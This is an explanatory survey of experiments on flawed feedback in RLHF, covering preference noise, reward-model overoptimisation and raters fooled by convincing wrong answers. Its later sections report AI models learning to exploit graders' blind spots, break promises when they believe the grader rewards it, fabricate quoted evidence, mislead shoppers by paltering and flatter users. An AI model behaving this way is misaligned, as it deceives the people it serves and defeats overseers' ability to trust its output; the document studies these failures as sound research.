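The theorems describe idealised raters, often with unlimited data. Training experiments measure how much a known amount of bad feedback harms the performance of a system that learns from limited data. Researchers usually replace the human rater with a program whose standards they know, make the program err in a chosen way, and score the trained model by the original standards. They could not do this with people, because nobody knows exactly when a real rater is wrong.

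### Random mistakes on a limited budget

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of simulated teachers for testing algorithms that learn from preferences. Each teacher compares two short clips of robot behaviour. A perfect teacher always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and each of the others departs from this in one way. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs most often when the clips have nearly equal rewards. Others give too much weight to the end of a clip, call close pairs ties, or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything useful.

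Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms with these teachers on two walking-robot tasks and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into place. Both algorithms learned fairly well from correct labels, but often performed poorly when the teacher made mistakes, even at an error rate of 10%. On the harder walking task, teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect teacher. So it can help to let raters skip a pair or declare a tie, as Christiano and colleagues did. Projects that rate text usually don't allow ties.

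The most systematic measurements for language models come from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter model wrote pairs of summaries or chatbot replies. The researchers labelled each pair using the larger model's scores, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained the smaller model on them by direct preference optimisation. They then counted how often the larger model scored the trained model's output above the starting model's.

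When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, giving a win rate above one half, but did harm at 50%, where the labels carried no information.

The damage may accelerate because a majority vote needs disproportionately more judgements as noise increases. If each judgement is wrong with probability n, the number needed for a given level of confidence is roughly proportional to n(1 − n) / (0.5 − n)². Compared with 20% noise, 30% noise requires about three times as many judgements, 40% about 13 times and 45% about 56 times. Random errors cancel out with enough data, but Gao and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, as a real project's budget would.

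Real projects may be close to the steep part of this curve. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences on one set of questions disagreed with the reference verdict. They found that a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model generally did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Dropping the pairs with the least certain labels helped with some kinds of noise.

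Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: labels flipped at random, mistakes concentrated on close pairs, and random errors added to each response's score. At the same rate, all three did similar harm, and they concluded that the rate of noise matters more than the type. That conclusion does not extend to systematic error, because none of the three favours a particular sort of wrong answer. Suppose two datasets each have 30% wrong labels. In one, the mistakes are spread evenly, so the better response still wins most comparisons on every kind of question. In the other, raters are wrong 90% of the time on a third of the questions and never wrong on the rest. A model trained on the second dataset will learn to prefer the worse response on that third of the questions.

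*AlpacaFarm* (2023) came closer to that kind of error by using large language models as simulated raters. Their judgements of chatbot replies agreed closely with people's, and they shared some human biases, such as a preference for longer answers and for lists. They also had biases of their own, and the best training settings for simulated feedback differed from the best settings for human feedback. The comparison group was only 13 crowd workers. Simulated raters are a cheap way to try out training methods, but a developer can't assume that they cause the same damage as people would.

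### Raters who each know one area

Errors can also depend on whether a question falls within the rater's field. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) simulates four teachers, each of whom judges reliably in one region of a task and less reliably further away. It multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability factor. If one option scores 3 points higher, cutting the factor from 1 to 0.1 lowers the teacher's chance of picking it from 95% to 57%.

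The learning system had to balance a pole on a cart or make a two-legged figure walk. In the baseline, a randomly chosen teacher answered each question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman compared this with sending each question to the teacher most reliable on it, and then tried different ways of choosing which pairs to ask about. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

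| Who answers | Which pairs the system asks about | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | Pairs on which its reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable teacher | Pairs on which its reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable teacher | Pairs of similar behaviours | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable teacher | A mixture of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

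Asking the right teacher more than tripled the reward for walking. The gain in pole balancing was also large, but its size is quite uncertain because there were five runs and they varied a lot. The choice of pairs mattered because some pairs combined behaviours from two teachers' regions, and no teacher could judge those well. Asking about similar behaviours avoids this problem, but the behaviours can be too alike for the system to learn much from comparing them, which may be why this approach did worse in pole balancing.

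These results are probably the best that matching questions to experts could achieve in this setting, because the system had exact figures for each teacher's reliability on each question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that no developer has this information about people. The experiment also makes the problem easier because a teacher outside its region guesses more or less evenly, whereas a person outside their field may hold a confident misconception.

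### When the student knows more than the supervisor

Unlike a robot controller trained from scratch, a large language model has already learned a great deal from text before any rater sees its output, so it may be able to correctly answer a question that its rater gets wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) examines this situation by using a weaker model, in place of a human supervisor, to label training examples for a stronger one. The hope is that the labels will draw out what the stronger model has already learned about the task, so that it outperforms its supervisor.

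Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, gets 80% right, and makes its mistakes at random. A student that already understands reviews can match 80% of the labels by applying what it knows, and no simple rule matches more. If training stops there, the student will be right nearly every time, but if training continues too long, it starts to memorise the individual mistakes and gets worse.

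Now suppose that the supervisor mislabels only sarcastic reviews, because it takes them literally. A capable student can recognise sarcasm, so it can match every label by labelling those reviews according to their literal meaning. Training then rewards the student for copying this systematic error, and a more capable student can copy it more precisely. Random errors are hard to imitate because they have no pattern to learn.

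*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* therefore lists properties that a successful student should have. The student should be able to disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, its answers should be consistent with one another, and the concept it applies should come naturally to it. Researchers may be able to measure some of these properties without knowing the right answers. However, the properties don't prove that the student is correct, because a common human misconception could also be consistent, and natural to a model that has read a great deal of human writing.

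Later theory has made the conditions more exact. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower limits on the student's error in classification tasks. The main constraints are the quality of the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor needs to be accurate and also well calibrated, which means that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The student must also avoid excessive training on the supervisor's labels. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves under certain assumptions that

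student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

The formula's assumptions rule out a student who disagrees and is wrong. Read without them, the formula seems to suggest that any disagreement is an improvement. A developer who cannot check the answers will find it hard to tell whether the assumptions hold.

### Optimising past the peak

The experiments on weak supervision concern what a model learns from labels. RLHF also searches for outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures what happens when this search goes too far. One reward model, the gold standard, replaces the human raters and labels the comparisons. The researchers train a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels, then optimise a language model against the proxy and track the scores from both reward models.

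At first, both scores rise. Eventually the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, which the paper calls overoptimisation. This happens with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

Selection is part of the cause, because picking the highest-scoring response favours both good responses and ones the proxy has overrated. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, about half of the top response's lead over the average will be error. Quality still improves in that case, but only half as fast as the score. Quality can fall if the proxy's errors grow faster than real differences in quality as responses become more unusual, which is plausible because the proxy saw few such responses in training.

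For reinforcement learning, the gold score R follows a simple curve. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and the starting score set to zero,

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. This β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty in the RLHF objective. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gold score returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far. Because the KL divergence is the square of d, it is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, drops to 1.1 at 80 and reaches zero at about 148.

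α and β change smoothly and predictably as the reward model gets larger, but the effect of more preference data is less regular. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments varied the dataset size without finding an explicit law for it, so developers have no formula for how much further they could train if they collected more labels.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point during training, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

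The gold standard in the 2022 experiments is right by definition, so the curve describes the gap between what raters approve and what the reward model predicts they will approve. It does not include the additional gap between what raters approve and what developers want. In a real project, developers can track human approval during training and stop when it peaks. But if the raters are mistaken, true quality may have peaked earlier or never risen, and developers can't tell this from the raters' approval.

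### Models that track what the grader rewards

All the experiments described so far examine how errors in feedback affect the model's behaviour. In 2026, researchers studied what the model learns to aim for. A model can learn thousands of separate habits that happen to earn reward, or it can learn to work out what its grader wants and supply it. A model that does the second could exploit a grader's blind spot on a new task, even if it had never been rewarded for that particular mistake.

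*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four training environments, each with a deliberate flaw, such as a misleading measure of success or a task in which the model evaluates itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. This result alone doesn't show whether a model is pursuing reward in general or has only learned to exploit one particular flaw.

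Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, designed a test that can separate the two. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The full paper, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The experiments use automated graders, so they provide only indirect evidence about human raters.

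The researchers take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers code written in style A and users prefer style B. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses style A more often than the second does, the model is favouring the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to include both preferences, because a model trained only on the grader's might treat it as the users' preference too. The researchers use documents rather than a prompt to convey the preferences because a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

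They applied this method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model generally sided with the grader over users or developers more often as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

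| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model looks more honest than the early one if it believes that honesty earns reward, and much less honest if it believes the opposite. A developer who tested it only under a grader that rewards honesty would misjudge how it behaves elsewhere.

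To check that the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of the model Kimi K2.5 that had learned the cheating less thoroughly shifted far less.

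In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the trend with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

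Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses why a trait appears in one training run and not in another. They introduce trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared way to test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative.

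*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible explanation, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose developers divide training equally among 50 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind can earn extra reward in only 2% of episodes, while a habit of working out what the grader wants may earn it in nearly all of them. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, variety must increase by about the same factor for it to become dominant.

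If this is right, adding more kinds of task to counter flawed feedback dilutes the influence of any single mistaken grader but also strengthens the one habit that lets a model find every grader's mistakes.

### What simulated raters leave out

A simulated rater has a definite standard, even when it applies that standard badly. The experiments therefore leave out raters who interpret the instructions differently and raters who have no view. They also leave out how people change over weeks of work, such as through fatigue.

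The most important omission from these experiments is the change in a real rater's error rate as the model learns. Gao and colleagues drew all their pairs from the starting model, so the simulated rater never saw what the trained model wrote. The teachers in *B-Pref* judge new behaviour throughout training, but the one with a 10% error rate keeps that rate to the end. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's teachers do become less reliable when the system moves outside their regions, but they then guess, so the system gains nothing in particular by moving there.

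Human raters' error rate can rise even if they judge every answer the same way as before. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, 36% are obviously wrong and 4% are wrong but convincing. Raters approve the correct and the convincing answers and reject the rest. Training that fully optimises for approval removes the obviously wrong answers but keeps the ratio of correct to convincing wrong answers at 15 to 1, because raters reward both equally. The share of answers that raters misjudge therefore rises from 4% to about 6%.

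| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 93.75% |
| Obviously wrong answers | 36% | 0% |
| Wrong but convincing answers | 4% | 6.25% |
| Answers that raters approve | 64% | 100% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | 10% | 100% |

The model has improved a great deal, but the raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept as correct, has gone from 10% to 100%, so further feedback from them can't remove the remaining errors. The result is worse on harder questions. If the model starts with 10% of its answers correct, 80% obviously wrong and 10% convincingly wrong, it ends up right half the time, while the raters accept every answer.

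In this example, training only selects among errors that the model already made. Training could also teach the model to write more convincing errors, which experiments with human judges have tested for. In either case, the error rate may be far higher after training than when the developer measured it beforehand, so gold labels need to cover the current model's output as well as the answers that raters saw at the start.

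## Experiments in which people judge wrong but convincing answers

Testing whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot requires human rather than simulated raters, a model from before and after RLHF, and questions with gold labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, including many more of the wrong ones, although the answers were hardly more accurate. Another group has since found faults in how the models were trained that change what the result means.

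### Two tasks with known answers

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 3,700 words. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark that counts a program as correct only if it passes every test for the problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

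The researchers used two models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained both on example answers and then applied RLHF. For reading, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from verdicts that people gave, without time limits, on arguments of this kind. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public write prompts and compare two models' replies. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

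People then judged the model's answers from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five hired readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had used a trial round to screen out careless raters and people who simply agreed with the model. Raters did not know which version had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice. Raters stated how confident they were that each answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

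| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. To compare false positives fairly, Wen and colleagues used only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 for each row of the table.

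The 58.5% error rate on two-option questions is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because of the scoring rule. The rule treated unsure raters as rejecting the answer, and so counted them as mistaken whenever the model was right. It also makes the false positive rates conservative, because unsure raters did not count as accepting wrong answers.

Error rates rose for most individual raters (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming), so a few gullible raters do not explain the change. Reduced effort does not explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

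Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. So in these experiments, most of the increase in convincing wrong answers came from using rewards that could be given to wrong answers, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### What the convincing answers looked like

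One reading question asked about the effects of redirecting money towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model chose the wrong option, that publishers would gain funds. Before RLHF, the model argued that publishers could spend the subscription income they would no longer be collecting, which makes little sense. After RLHF, it supported its answer with passages presented as quotations, which named economists and gave national gains in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. The figures concern whole economies, so they would not have supported a claim about publishers' income even if genuine. The rater was persuaded: "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

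Other arguments used real but irrelevant fragments of the passage. Many were more consistent than before RLHF, when the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Such contradictions gave raters an easy reason to reject the answer.

In one programming problem, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 roubles, each holding a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The program has to work out whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The program the model wrote before RLHF looked up the two previous people in the queue without checking that they existed, and the rater saw this fault by reading the code. The program it wrote after RLHF had no such obvious mistake, so the rater wrote five tests. The rater accepted the program because it passed all five, although it was also wrong.

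Programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). Raters who could not follow the code tested it instead. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The rater rejected the program written before RLHF, which was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

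Wen and colleagues tried to detect such answers from their models' internal activity. The method they used did little better than guessing, although it had almost perfectly identified the bad programs of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### The passages missing from training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training code for the reading task cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of a typical story's length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all.

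A model in that position can seldom work out the right answer, and its grader can't recognise one, so the model can usually only guess and argue well. In the re-run, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the original experiment with the general reward model, the models' accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after, which is what guessing would achieve.

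Chandna and colleagues then repeated that training with the full story available to both the model and the reward model. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could take in the longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but removed the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This is strong evidence against the claim that standard RLHF produced the misleading answers. Wen and colleagues had presented their procedure as ordinary practice and did not mention the missing text in their paper. They replied that limited information was part of the design, since real raters cannot check long documents either. That fairly describes hurried raters, but a rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation, while a reward model that never receives the passage cannot distinguish a real quotation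 from an invented one.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues had little computing power, tested only the general reward model, and did not repeat the study with human raters. They report that the problem disappeared even without the full stories, but they defined the problem as reward going up while accuracy goes down. That definition excludes a model whose accuracy stays near chance while its wrong answers become more convincing, which is the case that matters most for raters.

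The human half of the experiment therefore still shows that people accepted invented evidence more often when it came in a coherent argument, even though they had the passage in front of them and earned more for correct verdicts. The re-run is encouraging on the separate question of how often normal training produces such arguments, because training made the model more accurate once it could reach the right answer and the grader could see the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the reported effect is probably inflated.

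### Programs that pass the easy tests

This criticism applies less to the programming result, which has a different weakness. Training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and the raters mostly judged programs by writing a few easy tests, so the rise in approval is unsurprising.

Wen and colleagues checked that their rule resembled human judgement. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of raters, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another, and higher than the 0.49 between raters and the truth. So the rule imitated these raters reasonably well, including their tendency to miss what simple tests miss. But the training didn't use human verdicts, and a reward model trained on programmers' verdicts might also have learned other preferences, such as one for readable code.

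Much of the rise in false positives could come from selection alone, as in the earlier example where training removed only the obviously wrong answers. Here, training would remove the programs that fail easy tests and leave the wrong programs that pass the raters' own easy tests.

Selection doesn't explain the harder-to-read code as easily. Chandna and colleagues point to another possible cause, which is that the training set-up limited programs to 384 tokens and may have favoured dense code. The set-up also cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. Nobody has shown how much either limit contributed.

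### Time and confidence

Raters could not read a whole QuALITY passage in three minutes, since 3,700 words take about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. They could look up a name or a quotation, but they could not check whether an argument left out something important elsewhere in the story. The people who set the gold labels could read everything. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare raters of different ability, so their results don't show how much an extra ten minutes would help.

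The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model, which learned from judgements made without time limits, and by 23.5 points with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. This comparison does not settle whether unhurried judgements would help. The people who made them had other aids but not the whole story, and the reward model had none of the story, so it was unlikely to learn much from their extra care.

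After RLHF, readers more often accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers mainly did so with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. The programmers' stated confidence needs careful interpretation because it affected their pay. At full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75%, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one $2, while "unsure" always earned $2. Someone with an even chance of being right could expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as true probabilities. The pay scheme was the same before and after RLHF, so it doesn't explain why false positives increased.

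### Shopping assistants that promise too much

An experiment on shopping advice shows more clearly how misplaced approval can teach a model to make false claims. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping assistants for a shopper choosing among three products. The assistant had a table of the products' features, with some entries missing. The shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, and would have to ask the assistant which ones had it.

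A larger language model played the shopper. It talked to the assistant, decided what to buy, and gave feedback before learning whether the product met the requirement. As training went on, the shopper's satisfaction rose while the true value of its purchases fell, eventually below zero, which is worse than buying nothing.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what these assistants claimed in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, then counted how often the assistant claimed that it did.

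| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 50% chance that a product has the feature. Before RLHF, a positive claim from the assistant should raise that estimate to about 88% (87.5 / (87.5 + 11.8)). After RLHF, the assistant is more pleasing to talk to, but the same claim should raise the estimate only to 59%.

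After RLHF, the assistants' claims about the products were less closely tied to what they appeared to believe. Liang and colleagues asked the assistants multiple-choice questions about the products' features and used the probability they gave each answer as a rough measure of belief. They then calculated an index, 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between those beliefs and the assistants' claims. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs exactly or reverse them exactly, and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The claims had also drifted away from the facts more than the beliefs had, which suggests that the assistants had not simply become confused about the products.

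After RLHF, both false claims and paltering became more common. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. It became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured. After RLHF, it was associated with a drop of 0.89 in the value of the shopper's choice, compared with 0.49 before, on a scale from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the best one.

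The figures for paltering are less reliable than those for false claims. Another AI model did the labelling, and when people labelled the same kinds of language, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18. But the model's labels matched the human verdict whenever at least 80% of people agreed. The increases were also far smaller outside the shopping task, between about 4% and 10% on two other sets of prompts.

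The feedback came from a simulated shopper, so this experiment can't show how often human raters would reward the same claims. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the details of the simulation. The shopper rewarded the claims because it couldn't check the features before giving feedback, and good news is more satisfying than bad. The experiment demonstrates deceptive inflation, in which a policy gains approval because people overestimate what it has done for them.

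### Assertive wording and agreement

Researchers studied what sways raters before anyone measured how training affects people's false positives. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated model outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked people to mark errors in them. Assertiveness distorted people's judgements of errors, and they preferred the more assertive outputs. Overall preference scores captured many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that RLHF makes outputs more assertive. If it does, training makes assertiveness, which people use to judge reliability, a less informative cue.

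*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. For each one, raters saw a user stating the misconception and two replies, one that corrected it with an explanation and one that argued for it. Five people judged each pair without looking anything up.

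People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability that the model Claude 2 gave of each statement being true. They made the false replies unusually strong by telling a model to deceive subtly and choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to skilled deception, but not how often a normally trained model deceives this skillfully, which is why Wen and colleagues avoided any instruction to deceive. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 266 statements may be true.

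The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false reply to the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction was bare, such as "I don't think that's right", it preferred the false reply for 95% of all the misconceptions. In another test, it chose among 4,096 replies from the model that had been told to deceive, a few of which were truthful anyway. It picked a truthful reply for about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, while a perfect judge could have found one for about three-quarters.

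Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful replies.

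Studies from 2026 support a narrower version of the claim, which people drew from these results for some years, that preference data teaches models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If an analysis ignores whether the user was right, it will count a rater's correct preference for agreement as a taste for flattery.

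*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared sycophancy in preference data with sycophancy in the example answers that models imitate at an earlier stage of training. It identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training example matched it. Preference data scored higher for only one of the models studied, OLMo 3. This is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began. Preference training may still contribute to sycophancy, because optimisation can magnify a small bias towards flattery in the comparisons. Two datasets with similar amounts of flattery may therefore have different effects.

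### Fooled, or pleased

A rater may choose a false but agreeable answer because they believe it or because they like being agreed with, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that we can't tell which from the choice alone. A rater who is fooled needs time, evidence or expertise, while one who likes being agreed with needs a different question, such as "Which answer is correct?" instead of "Which is better?".

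The most direct way to tell them apart is to reveal the truth and ask for a second rating. Liang and colleagues did this with 200 people in the shopping task. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on feedback that a simulated shopper gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Participants talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

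| Assistant trained on | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating afterwards | Share who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback given after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

These people were fooled. They rated the two assistants almost equally at first, then lowered their rating of one by more than a point when they learned what it had led them to buy. If they had simply enjoyed the good news, the second rating should have stayed closer to the first. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with pretend purchases, and it gave people a clear requirement, so they had good reason to care about the facts.

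Sharma and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions also mostly measures whether raters are fooled. The raters were judging replies to someone else, so a reply that agreed with the misconception did not flatter them, though some may have held the same misconception. The researchers' analysis of preference data can't separate being fooled from being flattered, because the data record what people chose and not what they believed.

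Some people fail to detect errors even in feedback on their own work. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students received AI feedback on their solutions to physics problems. About 20% of the feedback contained errors, but only two students mentioned any in their written comments. On average, students rated the feedback's correctness at 4.3 when it was correct and 4.0 when it was incorrect. The difference was not statistically significant, but only nine ratings were of incorrect feedback, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

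There is less evidence that people knowingly prefer a pleasant falsehood. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. Their trust suggests that they thought the advice was good, not that they recognised it as flattery and wanted it anyway. Such advice also has no answer key, so an experimenter can't reveal the right answer and see who changes their mind.

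The balance between the two probably depends on who gives the feedback. A hired rater who is paid for accuracy and is reading a stranger's conversation has little to gain from flattery, while someone rating a reply about their own essay or quarrel has more. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction between hired annotators and users, and note that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. The best-known example of users' approval helping to make a product too flattering is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

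## How often raters disagree, and why

Researchers could count raters' mistakes in the experiments with human judges because every question had an answer key. Most preference data have no answer key, so developers instead check whether raters agree with one another, and raters quite often disagree.

### Agreement in published projects

The earliest agreement figures were low. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), when choosing the best of four summaries, a labeler agreed with one of the paper's authors only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers and fired the worst performers. Their labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time on the two-way comparisons used to train the reward model.

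Around that average, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained model. Raters probably face more pairs like these as a model improves and its bad outputs become rarer.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing rather than the quality of their labels. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor.

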